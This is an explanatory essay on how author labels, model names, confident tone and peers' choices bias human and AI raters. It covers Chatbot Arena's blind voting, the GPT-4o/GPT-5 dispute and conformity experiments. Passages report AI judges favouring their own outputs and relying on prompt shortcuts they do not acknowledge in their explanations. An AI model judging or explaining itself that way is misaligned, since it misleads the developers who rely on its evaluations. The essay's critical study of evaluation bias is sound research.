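The preference of "over 30%" for human labels in the abstract is a relative increase. In the rephrasing task, true labels raised the share choosing the human's text from 48.8% by 16 percentage points, or about a third. The label effect in the last column compares true labels with swapped ones, as in Haverals and Martin's experiment, where it was 13.7 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry model, the human label adds about 0.7 points in the rephrasing task, compared with 0.28 for Queneau's name.

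The label mattered as much for readability as for arguments. This is odd, because readers can judge readability from the text alone, whereas they might suspect an AI's argument of containing invented facts. Zhu and colleagues checked some of the AI texts and noticed no invented facts. They suspect "human ego" plays a role, but they didn't test this.

Haste is another possibility. Zhu and colleagues discarded responses completed in under 20 seconds, but even 25 seconds is too short to read a news article and two summaries. A worker in a hurry can pick the text labelled "Human Generated" without reading either summary. That would count as deference by the definition used here, though it would have little to do with respect for human writers.

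The condition without labels also wasn't fully blind. Before choosing, workers had to guess which text a human had written, so they knew that an AI had written the other. They guessed right about half the time for paragraphs and arguments and 57% of the time for summaries. By guessing, workers in effect labelled the texts themselves. The comparison between true and swapped labels avoids this problem.

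### Popular questions and a small shift

The effect was much smaller when people compared whole answers to questions. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "What started WWII?" and "Why do bugs fly into lights?" They paired a human's answer from the site with an answer from one of four AI models. The 846 participants, recruited through Prolific, each chose one answer from each of up to five pairs. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants where the answers came from.

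Participants who didn't know the sources chose the human's answer 29% of the time, and those who did chose it 33% of the time. Despite the paper's title, people who knew which answer was the AI's still usually preferred it. They may have liked the extra detail in the AI answers, which averaged between 1,854 and 2,265 characters depending on the model, compared with 1,515 for the human ones. Length can't explain the difference between the two groups, though, because both saw answers from the same collection.

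The difference is 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 if the choices were independent. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Parshakov and colleagues estimate that knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human's answer by about 12%. They call this statistically significant, but they calculated the standard error by clustering participants by gender, a method that needs many more clusters than two or three. Treating each choice as independent gives a standard error of roughly 0.08 for a coefficient of 0.109, which would not be significant at the 5% level. There probably was a small shift towards human answers, but the evidence is weak. The paper's further claims, such as that only men reacted to the source, depend on the same kind of standard error.

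True labels shifted choices by about 15 points in the tasks that Zhu and colleagues set, four times as much as in Parshakov and colleagues' experiment. The Bradley-Terry model also gives a smaller shift for Parshakov and colleagues' experiment, 0.17 points compared with 0.66 in the rephrasing task. That model allows for the answers in their experiment being less evenly matched, which left fewer close choices for a label to tip. The two experiments also recruited people from different platforms and asked them different questions, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Parshakov and colleagues didn't swap any labels, so their result could also partly reflect how people read an answer once they know that AI is involved at all.

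### Health answers and where people looked

The third experiment recorded where people looked as well as what they thought. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) brought 40 people, nearly all without medical training, into a laboratory and showed each person 12 health questions with answers. Human professionals wrote some of the answers, and GPT-4o wrote the others. The researchers varied the label independently of the real author, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several statements, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

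| Real author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label raised trust by 0.13 points on average. According to the paper's main text, who actually wrote the answer had a smaller effect, but its table of averages shows a larger difference of 0.23 points in favour of GPT-4o. Participants trusted GPT-4o's answers with the AI label more than the professionals' answers with the human label.

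The score combines judgements that may reasonably depend on who wrote the answer, such as "I feel I can believe the information", with others that should not, such as "I can read the information easily". Reporting the label effect separately for each statement would help show whether participants were using the label as evidence about accuracy or favouring the human answers in general.

An eye tracker below the screen recorded each participant's gaze 60 times a second. Sun and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, separately for the label and the answer. Participants fixated more on the label when the answer was labeled as written by a human, and more on the answer when it was labeled as written by an AI.

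This is useful evidence that people noticed the labels and that the labels affected how they read. Ratings alone can't show this, particularly when a label seems to have no effect, because participants may have forgotten it or never read it. In the relationship advice experiment described below, 288 of 931 participants couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author.

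Gaze doesn't show why someone follows a label. A participant might look twice at the word "human" because she trusts doctors, because she is surprised that a person wrote such a fluent answer, or because she has guessed that the experiment is about labels, which wouldn't have been hard because each participant saw both labels in one session. Closer reading under an AI label could likewise mean suspicion of AI or curiosity about what it can do. Sun and colleagues accept that their gaze data show correlates of a judgement, not its cause. They could get closer to the cause by checking whether the people who looked most at the label also changed their scores most, although that still wouldn't separate respect for human expertise from a wish to please the experimenter.

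The paper's main text gives the label as "Human Authored", but the technical appendix says that the screen displayed "Human Professionals". If the appendix is right, participants were reacting to a claim of expertise as well as to human authorship.

### Null results and a much larger effect

Other recent experiments appear to contradict Sun and colleagues. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis set in advance. Participants rated advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending, written by people or by GPT-4. The researchers had picked texts that earlier readers found especially human, which made the false labels easier to believe. They concluded that the writing mattered much more than beliefs about who wrote it, and found only limited evidence of a penalty for AI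 labels.

In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, which kept 641 participants, the average differences between labels were similar to those for health answers. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the human label raised average ratings by 0.12 points for advice written by people and 0.22 points for GPT-4's advice, compared with 0.11 and 0.14 for health answers. Sun and colleagues reported a label effect, but Festor and colleagues did not, because their p-value of 3.8% missed their strict 1% threshold for significance. In both experiments, the real author affected ratings more than the label did. One weakness is that Festor and colleagues excluded people who misremembered the label, which left 268 participants in the AI group and only 155 in the group without a label. Those who remained may have differed between groups.

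*Know Your Author* (2026) likewise reports no reliable label effect on ratings of short fiction. The average rating was 4.72 for stories labelled as human, 4.52 for the same stories labelled as AI and 4.37 without a label. But the reported statistics imply only about 250 participants across the three groups, so the 0.20-point gap between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points. An effect as large as the one on relationship advice could easily go undetected.

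*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect in a study of bad arguments. The study showed 505 people 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw all the comments under one label or with no label, and rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

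| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The label changed ratings by about 0.8 points when a comment's reasoning was poor, but sound comments received similar ratings whatever the label. People who saw either of the human-led labels also finished faster, in about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the others. Together with the gaze data on health answers, this suggests that people read less critically when they think a human wrote the text.

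In this study, the human label raised ratings compared with no label, while the AI label had little effect. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier experiment. People in that experiment rated AI content higher than human content, but by a smaller margin when they knew who had produced what. The brief attributed the change mainly to favouritism towards humans rather than aversion to AI. An experiment that always shows a human label beside an AI one, like that of Zhu and colleagues, can't separate favouritism from aversion, because anything that helps one text hurts the other.

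### When the source is evidence

Following a source can be reasonable, as with the expert label on the tenant's question. Suppose a health answer tells people who take a certain blood-pressure drug to avoid grapefruit, and a rater without medical training has to estimate the chance that the answer is right. In the rater's experience, answers labelled "expert" are right 90% of the time and other answers 60% of the time. If the rater can't check the claim, the best estimate is 90% with the expert label and 60% without it.

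Usually the text provides some evidence too. Bayes' rule combines it with the label:

odds that the answer is right = odds given the label × P(clue if right) / P(clue if wrong)

A label should matter less the better a rater can check the claim. The starting odds that the answer is right are 9 to 1 with the label and 1.5 to 1 without it. Suppose the answer conflicts with something the rater half remembers from a leaflet, and such conflicts are three times as common when an answer is wrong. The odds fall to 3 to 1 with the label, or 75%, and to 0.5 to 1 without it, or 33%, so the label still makes a big difference. Now suppose the rater looks the drug up in a good reference book, and a conflict with the book is 100 times as common when an answer is wrong. The probability that the answer is right drops to about 8% with the label and 1.5% without it, so the rater should reject the answer either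 way.

By this standard, the experiments found almost the opposite of what they should have. People without medical training can't easily check a health answer, so the participants in *Label Effects* had the best reason to rely on the label, yet it changed their trust scores by only 0.13 points. If a score of 1 meant a 0% chance of being right and 5 meant 100%, the difference between 60% and 90% would be 1.2 points. Labels had large effects on judgments of readability and logic, even though all the evidence for those judgments is on the page. Nahar and colleagues chose fallacies because spotting them takes no outside knowledge. The comparison is rough, since the scales, labels and participants all differed, and people may think that AI and human professionals give about equally reliable health information. Still, it is hard to explain the effects on readability and logic as a sensible use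 of evidence.

Reasonable ratings of this kind still don't measure the text. Suppose a client sends the same rater 100 answers labelled "expert" and 100 without a label. The rater can't check any of them, so they give every expert answer 90 points and every unlabelled one 60. If 90 of the expert answers and 60 of the unlabelled ones are right, these scores are correct on average. But the ten wrong expert answers get the same 90 points as the right ones, so the client can't tell from the scores which to discard.

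People choosing which health answer to follow should therefore see accurate labels. To measure the quality of the answers, evaluators should hide the labels and use raters who can check the claims.

### Would an AI judge do better?

Developers increasingly have AI models score outputs in place of people. This avoids problems such as boredom and dependence on the client for more work, but the models may still react to labels. Sun and colleagues gave eight AI models the same rating task as their human participants, again varying the label and the real author separately. All eight gave answers higher trust scores when they were labeled as human than when they were labeled as AI, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

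They also tried a meaningless label, "[TAG]", in the same position. Its scores were closer to those under the human label, which suggests that the AI label lowered these models' trust more than the human label raised it. People in the study of fallacies seemed instead to raise their ratings for the human label.

In models whose internal workings could be inspected, Sun and colleagues measured attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input as it produces each word. Per word, the models gave more attention to the label than to the answer, and more to the human label than to the AI label. The researchers compare this pattern with the human gaze data. But the meaningless tag often drew the most attention without producing the highest scores, so heavy attention to a label doesn't show that the label raised the score.

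Nahar and colleagues found that labels had much less effect. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rated the logic of the news comments similarly under all five labelling conditions, and no difference between any two conditions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the eight models that judged health answers, so a model that passes a label test on one task may fail it on another. Perhaps labels influence models less when the text alone is enough to answer the question, though the two studies also used different prompts and statistical tests.

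The name of a particular model can also affect judgments. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts, then judge all of them with no names, true names and two arrangements of false names. Gemini picked its own posts as the best 45% of the time without names, 11% when they carried its own name and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time under its own name and 18% under Gemini's. When the models scored qualities such as coherence separately, the shifts were no larger than 12 percentage points.

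Saraf and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that, with one arrangement of false names, the judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. In their two examples, Gemini chose its own posts when they were labelled as Claude's, and Claude chose its own when they were labelled as ChatGPT's. A better reading is that the judges favoured posts labelled as Claude's and disfavoured those labelled as Gemini's. The exact sizes of the shifts are also unreliable, because the study used only ten titles and gave no margins of error.

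Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed names and prose style to test whether the idea of authorship alone affects a judge. Ten AI models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so none could recognise its own phrasing. All ten then scored the sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, the models' apparent preference for their own sets disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

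The researchers then added labels that described a set as the judge's own selection or as another language model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. In a further test on research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a constant from every score. The effect matters most when a model grades and revises its own drafts, because its input then often identifies whose work it is.

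Asking an AI judge to explain its score doesn't solve this either. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) found that AI judges relied on shortcuts placed in the prompt without acknowledging them. Similarly, the models in the Queneau experiment justified their choices with arguments about the text.

AI judges are much easier to test than people. As in the Queneau experiment, a developer can show the same judge the same text under both labels, in separate prompts, without the first affecting the second.

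## Hiding model names in Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o dispute

Model names could sway human raters as well as AI judges, since many people already have opinions about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, therefore hides the names until people have voted, but they can still reward a confident tone or a long answer.

### From votes to a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The visitor votes for one of the models or clicks "tie" or "both are bad", and can continue the conversation before voting if the first answers aren't enough to decide. Between April 2023 and January 2024, about 90,000 people cast around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

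Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses one score for each AI model, so it can rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, each gap in score is about 0.41, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time.

In 2024, Chatbot Arena favoured pairs of models whose results were still uncertain, because this produced precise estimates from fewer votes. In a simulation based on real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to reach a precision that random pairing reached with 6,800. To stop frequent pairs from dominating the ratings, Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of appearing. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores are higher by more than the margin of error.

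A visible model name could easily distort such a ranking. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, a win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, Queneau's name added about 0.28 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a famous AI brand had the same effect, its model would win 57% of votes against an equally good rival.

### Which votes Arena discards

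Arena ignores votes cast after the models' names appear, but an answer may include the model's name. Chiang and colleagues therefore searched the conversations for words such as "Claude" and "OpenAI" and removed any that contained them. People can often still recognise a model by its style, which a keyword filter can't detect.

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, adds rules for unreleased models. Companies can test several versions under codenames, and Arena shares the results with them privately. If a company later releases one of these models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for changes to the model and for luck in the earlier votes. If a company tested ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring version would on average win about 52.4% of its votes, even though its true win rate was 50%.

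Chiang and colleagues also tried to detect abnormal voters. For each vote, they calculated what share of earlier voters on the same pair had rated one of the models at least as favourably. They combined these shares across a person's votes and flagged the person if the result was too unlikely. Someone who voted 20 times in a row for models that only 20% of earlier voters had preferred would exceed the stricter of their two thresholds.

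They tested the method on 25 ordinary users and 25 users who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered nonsense. At the stricter threshold, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one ordinary user. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that describes the share of flagged users who were abnormal (13 of 14). By the usual definition, the true positive rate was 52%, because the method missed 12 of the 25 abnormal users.

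This method can find people who vote at random, but it is poorly suited to finding deference because it compares voters with one another. A person with unusual but sincere tastes looks suspicious. If most voters favoured the same brand, the method could flag the few who ignored it rather than the majority.

### Checking votes against experts

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues drew a random sample of 160 contests. In each, GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, had faced either the older GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama-2-13B, a small model from Meta. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the same answers without seeing the models' names. They spent three to five minutes on each contest and checked facts with a search engine.

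Voters agreed with the experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time on the contests with Llama and 79.4% on those with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues call the agreement high and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these contests, so two people who voted independently would often agree by chance. The paper gives each group's win rates, so one can calculate Cohen's kappa, the measure applied earlier to OpenAI's raters.

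| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement rate | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and first expert | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and second expert | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
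| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

These kappas are calculated as if nobody declared a tie. Ties would lower the agreement expected by chance and raise the kappas somewhat, but the agreement rates would still be much weaker evidence than they look.

High agreement with experts would not rule out deference either. If the names had been visible, a voter who chose GPT-4-Turbo every time without reading the answers would have agreed with the experts between 82.5% and 89.4% of the time, on the same assumption about ties. That is better than the real voters did in nearly every comparison. A harder test would use models of similar quality, where a voter has to read the answers to agree with an expert.

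In the check, voters and experts both preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama overall. Voters chose it somewhat less often, in 81.2% of contests compared with 86.9% and 89.4% for the experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

### Careless votes and questions without a right answer

Arena's visitors come for free access to AI models, and they don't have to vote carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated the effect of careless voting. They treated 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models as correct, then replaced some with random votes. When they replaced 10%, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th place and a Mistral model fell from 36th to 41st. The third model they followed stayed in 21st place.

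The scores may have barely changed despite the move of five places. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If a tenth of the votes are random, a model that would otherwise win 60% of the time wins 59%. A shift that small changes the order only where models are nearly tied, as many are in the middle of a long leaderboard. The paper gives only one ranking for each percentage of random votes, without a margin of error.

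Votes that all favour the same model do more damage. When Zhao and colleagues gave 10% of votes to a chosen model regardless of its answers, the three models they tested this way rose to 17th, 28th and 29th place. They were studying deliberate manipulation, but sincere fans who recognised their favourite model and always voted for it would have the same effect.

Zhao and colleagues also studied what they call arbitrary votes, which are cast on questions with no clearly better answer. Four motivated computer science students with unlimited time judged answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" They compared four pairs of models on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

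With only four students, these figures are imprecise, but they show why a website can't simply remove voters who disagree with the majority. On an open question, a careful voter may disagree as often as a careless one. Zhao and colleagues argue that such votes are still useful, because frequent disagreement suggests that the models are about equally good. They propose comparing each person's overall ranking of the models, since people may agree on which model is better in general but disagree about particular answers.

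Telling a genuine preference from deference by looking at a person's voting record would require many votes from that person, and the average visitor in the 2024 data had cast fewer than three. For most voters, Arena has to rely on the design of the page instead.

### Confident wording without a name

A voter who can't see a model's name may still be impressed by how it writes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone makes people overlook mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. Hidden instructions told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", or in simple or complex language. A baseline had no such instruction.

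The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of paid raters scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked 300 answers. The table shows how often the error-marking raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused to help.

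| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to raters | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The raters reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive answers, and at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers.

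The researchers' percentages correspond to 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. That difference could be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether assertive answers really contained more errors. But the raters thought they contained far fewer, and the researchers' check didn't support that. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't neutral judges. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Editing finished answers to sound more or less confident, without changing any facts, would be a cleaner test.

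By the definition used here, raters who trust a confident tone aren't deferring to status, because rewriting the answer would change their judgement. In practice, though, the tone may work much like an "expert" label, because a reader who can't easily check a claim takes confidence as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Moving or hiding labels can't reveal this effect.

Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores, at 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They suggest that training on people's preferences may increase a model's assertiveness faster than its quality, but they call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

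AI judges also keep most of their bias when model names are hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that eight models judging medical answers favoured their own without being told which model had written each one. Revealing the names reduced this self-preference by about 8%. The paper suggests that the judges respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning. A judge's answers may also reflect its own factual beliefs, which would make them seem more accurate to it.

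### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena tries to remove some of the influence of presentation through what it calls style control. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula with terms for features such as an answer's length and formatting. With ξ for a model's score and x for one such feature, the extended formula is:

P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ(A) − ξ(B) + β(x(A) − x(B))))

If x is length, β measures how much extra length raises an answer's chance of winning. β can be estimated separately from the models' scores because each model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the estimate of β is higher.

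Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 0.41 points, and its answers are always 200 words longer. If, across votes on all models, 100 extra words add 0.15 points, length accounts for 0.30 points of the lead. The remaining 0.11 points correspond to a win rate of about 53% for answers of equal length.

Style control can remove too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it contains a useful example, and the adjustment would then discount some of that usefulness as an effect of length. It also adjusts only for features that somebody has chosen to count. An answer can sound authoritative without being long or having headings, so correcting for length and formatting wouldn't remove the effect that Hosking and colleagues found.

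### The return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT's menu. As VentureBeat reported, users soon complained that GPT-5 was cold and robotic compared with GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option about a day after retiring it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* attributes the backlash to AI companies having judged new models mainly by test scores, without considering how a replacement would affect people who relied on the old one for work or company.

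The people who protested knew which model they were using. They may have disliked GPT-5's answers, been upset about losing a familiar product, or been influenced by other people's complaints. Ordinary deference to status is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as its smartest and most useful model. If the names affected their judgment, attachment to GPT-4o is a more likely reason.

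An anonymous developer created a website where people compared unnamed answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then learned which model they had preferred. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5, while a substantial share had preferred GPT-4o.

These posts are weak evidence about users in general. People chose whether to take the test and whether to post the result, and both choices may depend on what they think of the models. Suppose 1,000 people took the test and split evenly between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. If 10% of those who preferred GPT-5 posted their result, perhaps because it surprised them, and 8% of those who preferred GPT-4o posted theirs, readers would see 50 posts for GPT-5 and 40 for GPT-4o.

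An individual result isn't very informative either. In about a third of ten-round tests, a person clicking at random would choose one of the models at least seven times. Twenty rounds are better, but a split of at least 14 to 6 would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

The developer also told both models to write briefly and without formatting, because otherwise people could too easily tell which was which. But GPT-4o's fans liked its warm, expansive style, and the instruction to be brief may have removed some of what they missed. Visitors to the website also compared answers to prompts they hadn't written, whereas the protest was about a model that people had talked to for months.

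### Surge AI's comparison

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran a more careful comparison. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations with unnamed versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on personal subjects such as life advice, venting and casual conversation. Surge randomly chose which model to call "Model A" in each conversation.

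The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge calls this a slight preference in one place and "a clear preference" in another. Assuming the conversations were independent, the 5-point lead has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the result is also consistent with no preference. The margin of error may be larger, because many evaluators must have held more than one conversation.

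Surge's study avoided the problem of who decides to post by paying people to take part, but it has other limits. It left out technical questions, where GPT-5 might have done better. Evaluators also rated each answer on qualities such as emotional intelligence and sycophancy (excessive flattery) before giving their overall preference. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first checked answers for particular errors gave those errors more weight in their overall scores. Surge's checklist may likewise have drawn evaluators' attention to flattery, which they reported in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's.

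Surge funded the study itself and says no AI developer took part. It has a commercial interest in showing that human evaluations are useful, though this gives it no obvious reason to favour either model.

A nearly even split could mean that half the evaluators strongly preferred GPT-4o and the other half GPT-5, or that everyone was almost indifferent, so it doesn't prove that the protesters were imagining a difference. Several blind comparisons per person would distinguish the two cases. To learn whether the name mattered, Surge would also have needed a second group that saw the same answers with the names attached.

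### Experiments with false model names

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave people false model names. They recruited 162 people through Prolific and randomly assigned both the model each person used and the model they were told they were using. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. A page introduced the supposed model with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

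The researchers divided participants into three equal groups. The "oversold" group read about a better model than the one they used, the "undersold" group read about a worse one, and the third group read an accurate description. Before using the model, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 in the undersold group. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed less, at 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5.

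People who read about a better model expected more from it, which matters for rating if the difference lasts once they have seen the model's work. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but didn't close. However, the main text gives a significance test only for the gap before use. They also report that ratings fell further the more a model had been oversold, but this would happen even if what people had read had no lasting effect, since the ratings of oversold models started higher.

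People in the oversold group used weaker models on average, because nobody can oversell the best model in a family. If they still gave higher ratings at the end, the introduction must have more than offset this disadvantage, which strengthens the finding.

The introduction had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work, whereas using a better model clearly improved it. This evidence is also imprecise. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30). The introduction's estimated effect was a third as large as the better model's, and its margin of error included both zero and an effect almost as large as the model's.

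Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, reflect expectations "at least as much as the model itself". Their experiment doesn't support this for Arena, because their participants rated a single model whose supposed name they knew, while Arena voters compare two answers and see no names before they vote. The conclusion applies better to satisfaction surveys inside a product. The researchers recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations.

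Labelling a product "new" can change people's preferences. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and in being labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version, depending on the product type. Since neither version was better, even a weak influence could decide the choice, and some participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped the new version would win. A similar effect would have favoured GPT-5, so it can't explain the protest in the GPT-5 dispute.

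Neither experiment compared one company's name with another's. Morabito and colleagues swapped names only within the GPT and Claude families, and they note that the reputations of particular models remain untested. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, but they always knew which model wrote each answer, so we can't tell whether they were choosing by brand or by quality. Saraf and colleagues swapped these three names, but their judges were AI models. None of these studies therefore measures how much a human rater favours an answer because it is labelled "Claude" rather than "Gemini".

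Arena already collects some votes with model names visible, in a mode where visitors choose which two models to compare, and keeps these votes for research. Comparing them with the blind votes wouldn't isolate the effect of seeing a name, because Claude's fans may be more likely to choose Claude and may ask it different questions.

A proper test would take pairs of answers from blind votes and show them to new voters, with the true model names for one random group and swapped names for another. The researchers should also ask voters beforehand which company they prefer, since votes from fans of rival brands could cancel out in the average. If the label effect were as large as the 13.7 points that Haverals and Martin found, about 210 votes per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 4-point effect with the same chance would take about 2,500 votes per group, or 5,000 in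 total. Arena was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024.

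## Ratings given in sight of other people's ratings

Even when a rating page hides the models' names, raters may learn what other people think. The page may show how many people chose each answer, or a team may discuss hard cases as it works. The best-known experiments on this influence studied how people judged lines, songs and news comments rather than AI outputs. They matter for screening because conformity increases agreement between raters, which most quality checks reward.

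### A wrong majority

In experiments Solomon Asch first published in 1951, a student sat in a classroom with a group of Asch's accomplices and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes 123 male students who each faced a majority of usually seven to nine. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn, choosing a line that was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

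The comparisons were easy. Students in a control group, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong 0.7% of the time. Those who faced the majority were wrong 36.8% of the time. Of these 123 students, 29 made no errors and six were wrong on all 12 comparisons. Textbooks tend to emphasise the conformity. According to The Psychologist, a magazine, a review of 20 textbooks found that 16 mentioned the 75% or so of students who gave in at least once, but none mentioned the 95% who defied the majority at least once.

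In interviews, some students who had given in said that so many people were probably right. Others had seen the lines correctly but could not bear to oppose the group openly. These reasons match what Deutsch and Gerard called informational and normative influence.

Asch then let 14 students write their answers while the accomplices still spoke. The students' error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the original rate. He thought the group too small for a conclusive comparison, but the difference is about five standard errors by his published counts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. The condition was therefore not fully private, and the remaining errors can't be attributed to informational influence alone.

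In another variation, 18 students judged whether a line was longer or shorter than another. They failed to give the right answer on 26% of comparisons when the lines differed by three quarters of an inch, and on 57% when they differed by a quarter of an inch. The majority had more influence when the lines were closer in length, much as an "expert" label matters most when two answers are nearly equal.

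In the other, 19 students each faced the wrong majority 36 times. Most behaved consistently throughout, and nobody who held out for the first eight comparisons gave in later. A consistency check would therefore have approved most of the conformists along with the independent students.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied how people choose when they can see what others chose before them. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. They rated each song they played from one to five stars and could then download it.

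The researchers randomly assigned some people to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others belonged to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. Each world started with no downloads. The researchers used the independent condition to measure how popular the songs were without social influence, and compared the eight worlds to see how differently the same songs could fare with it.

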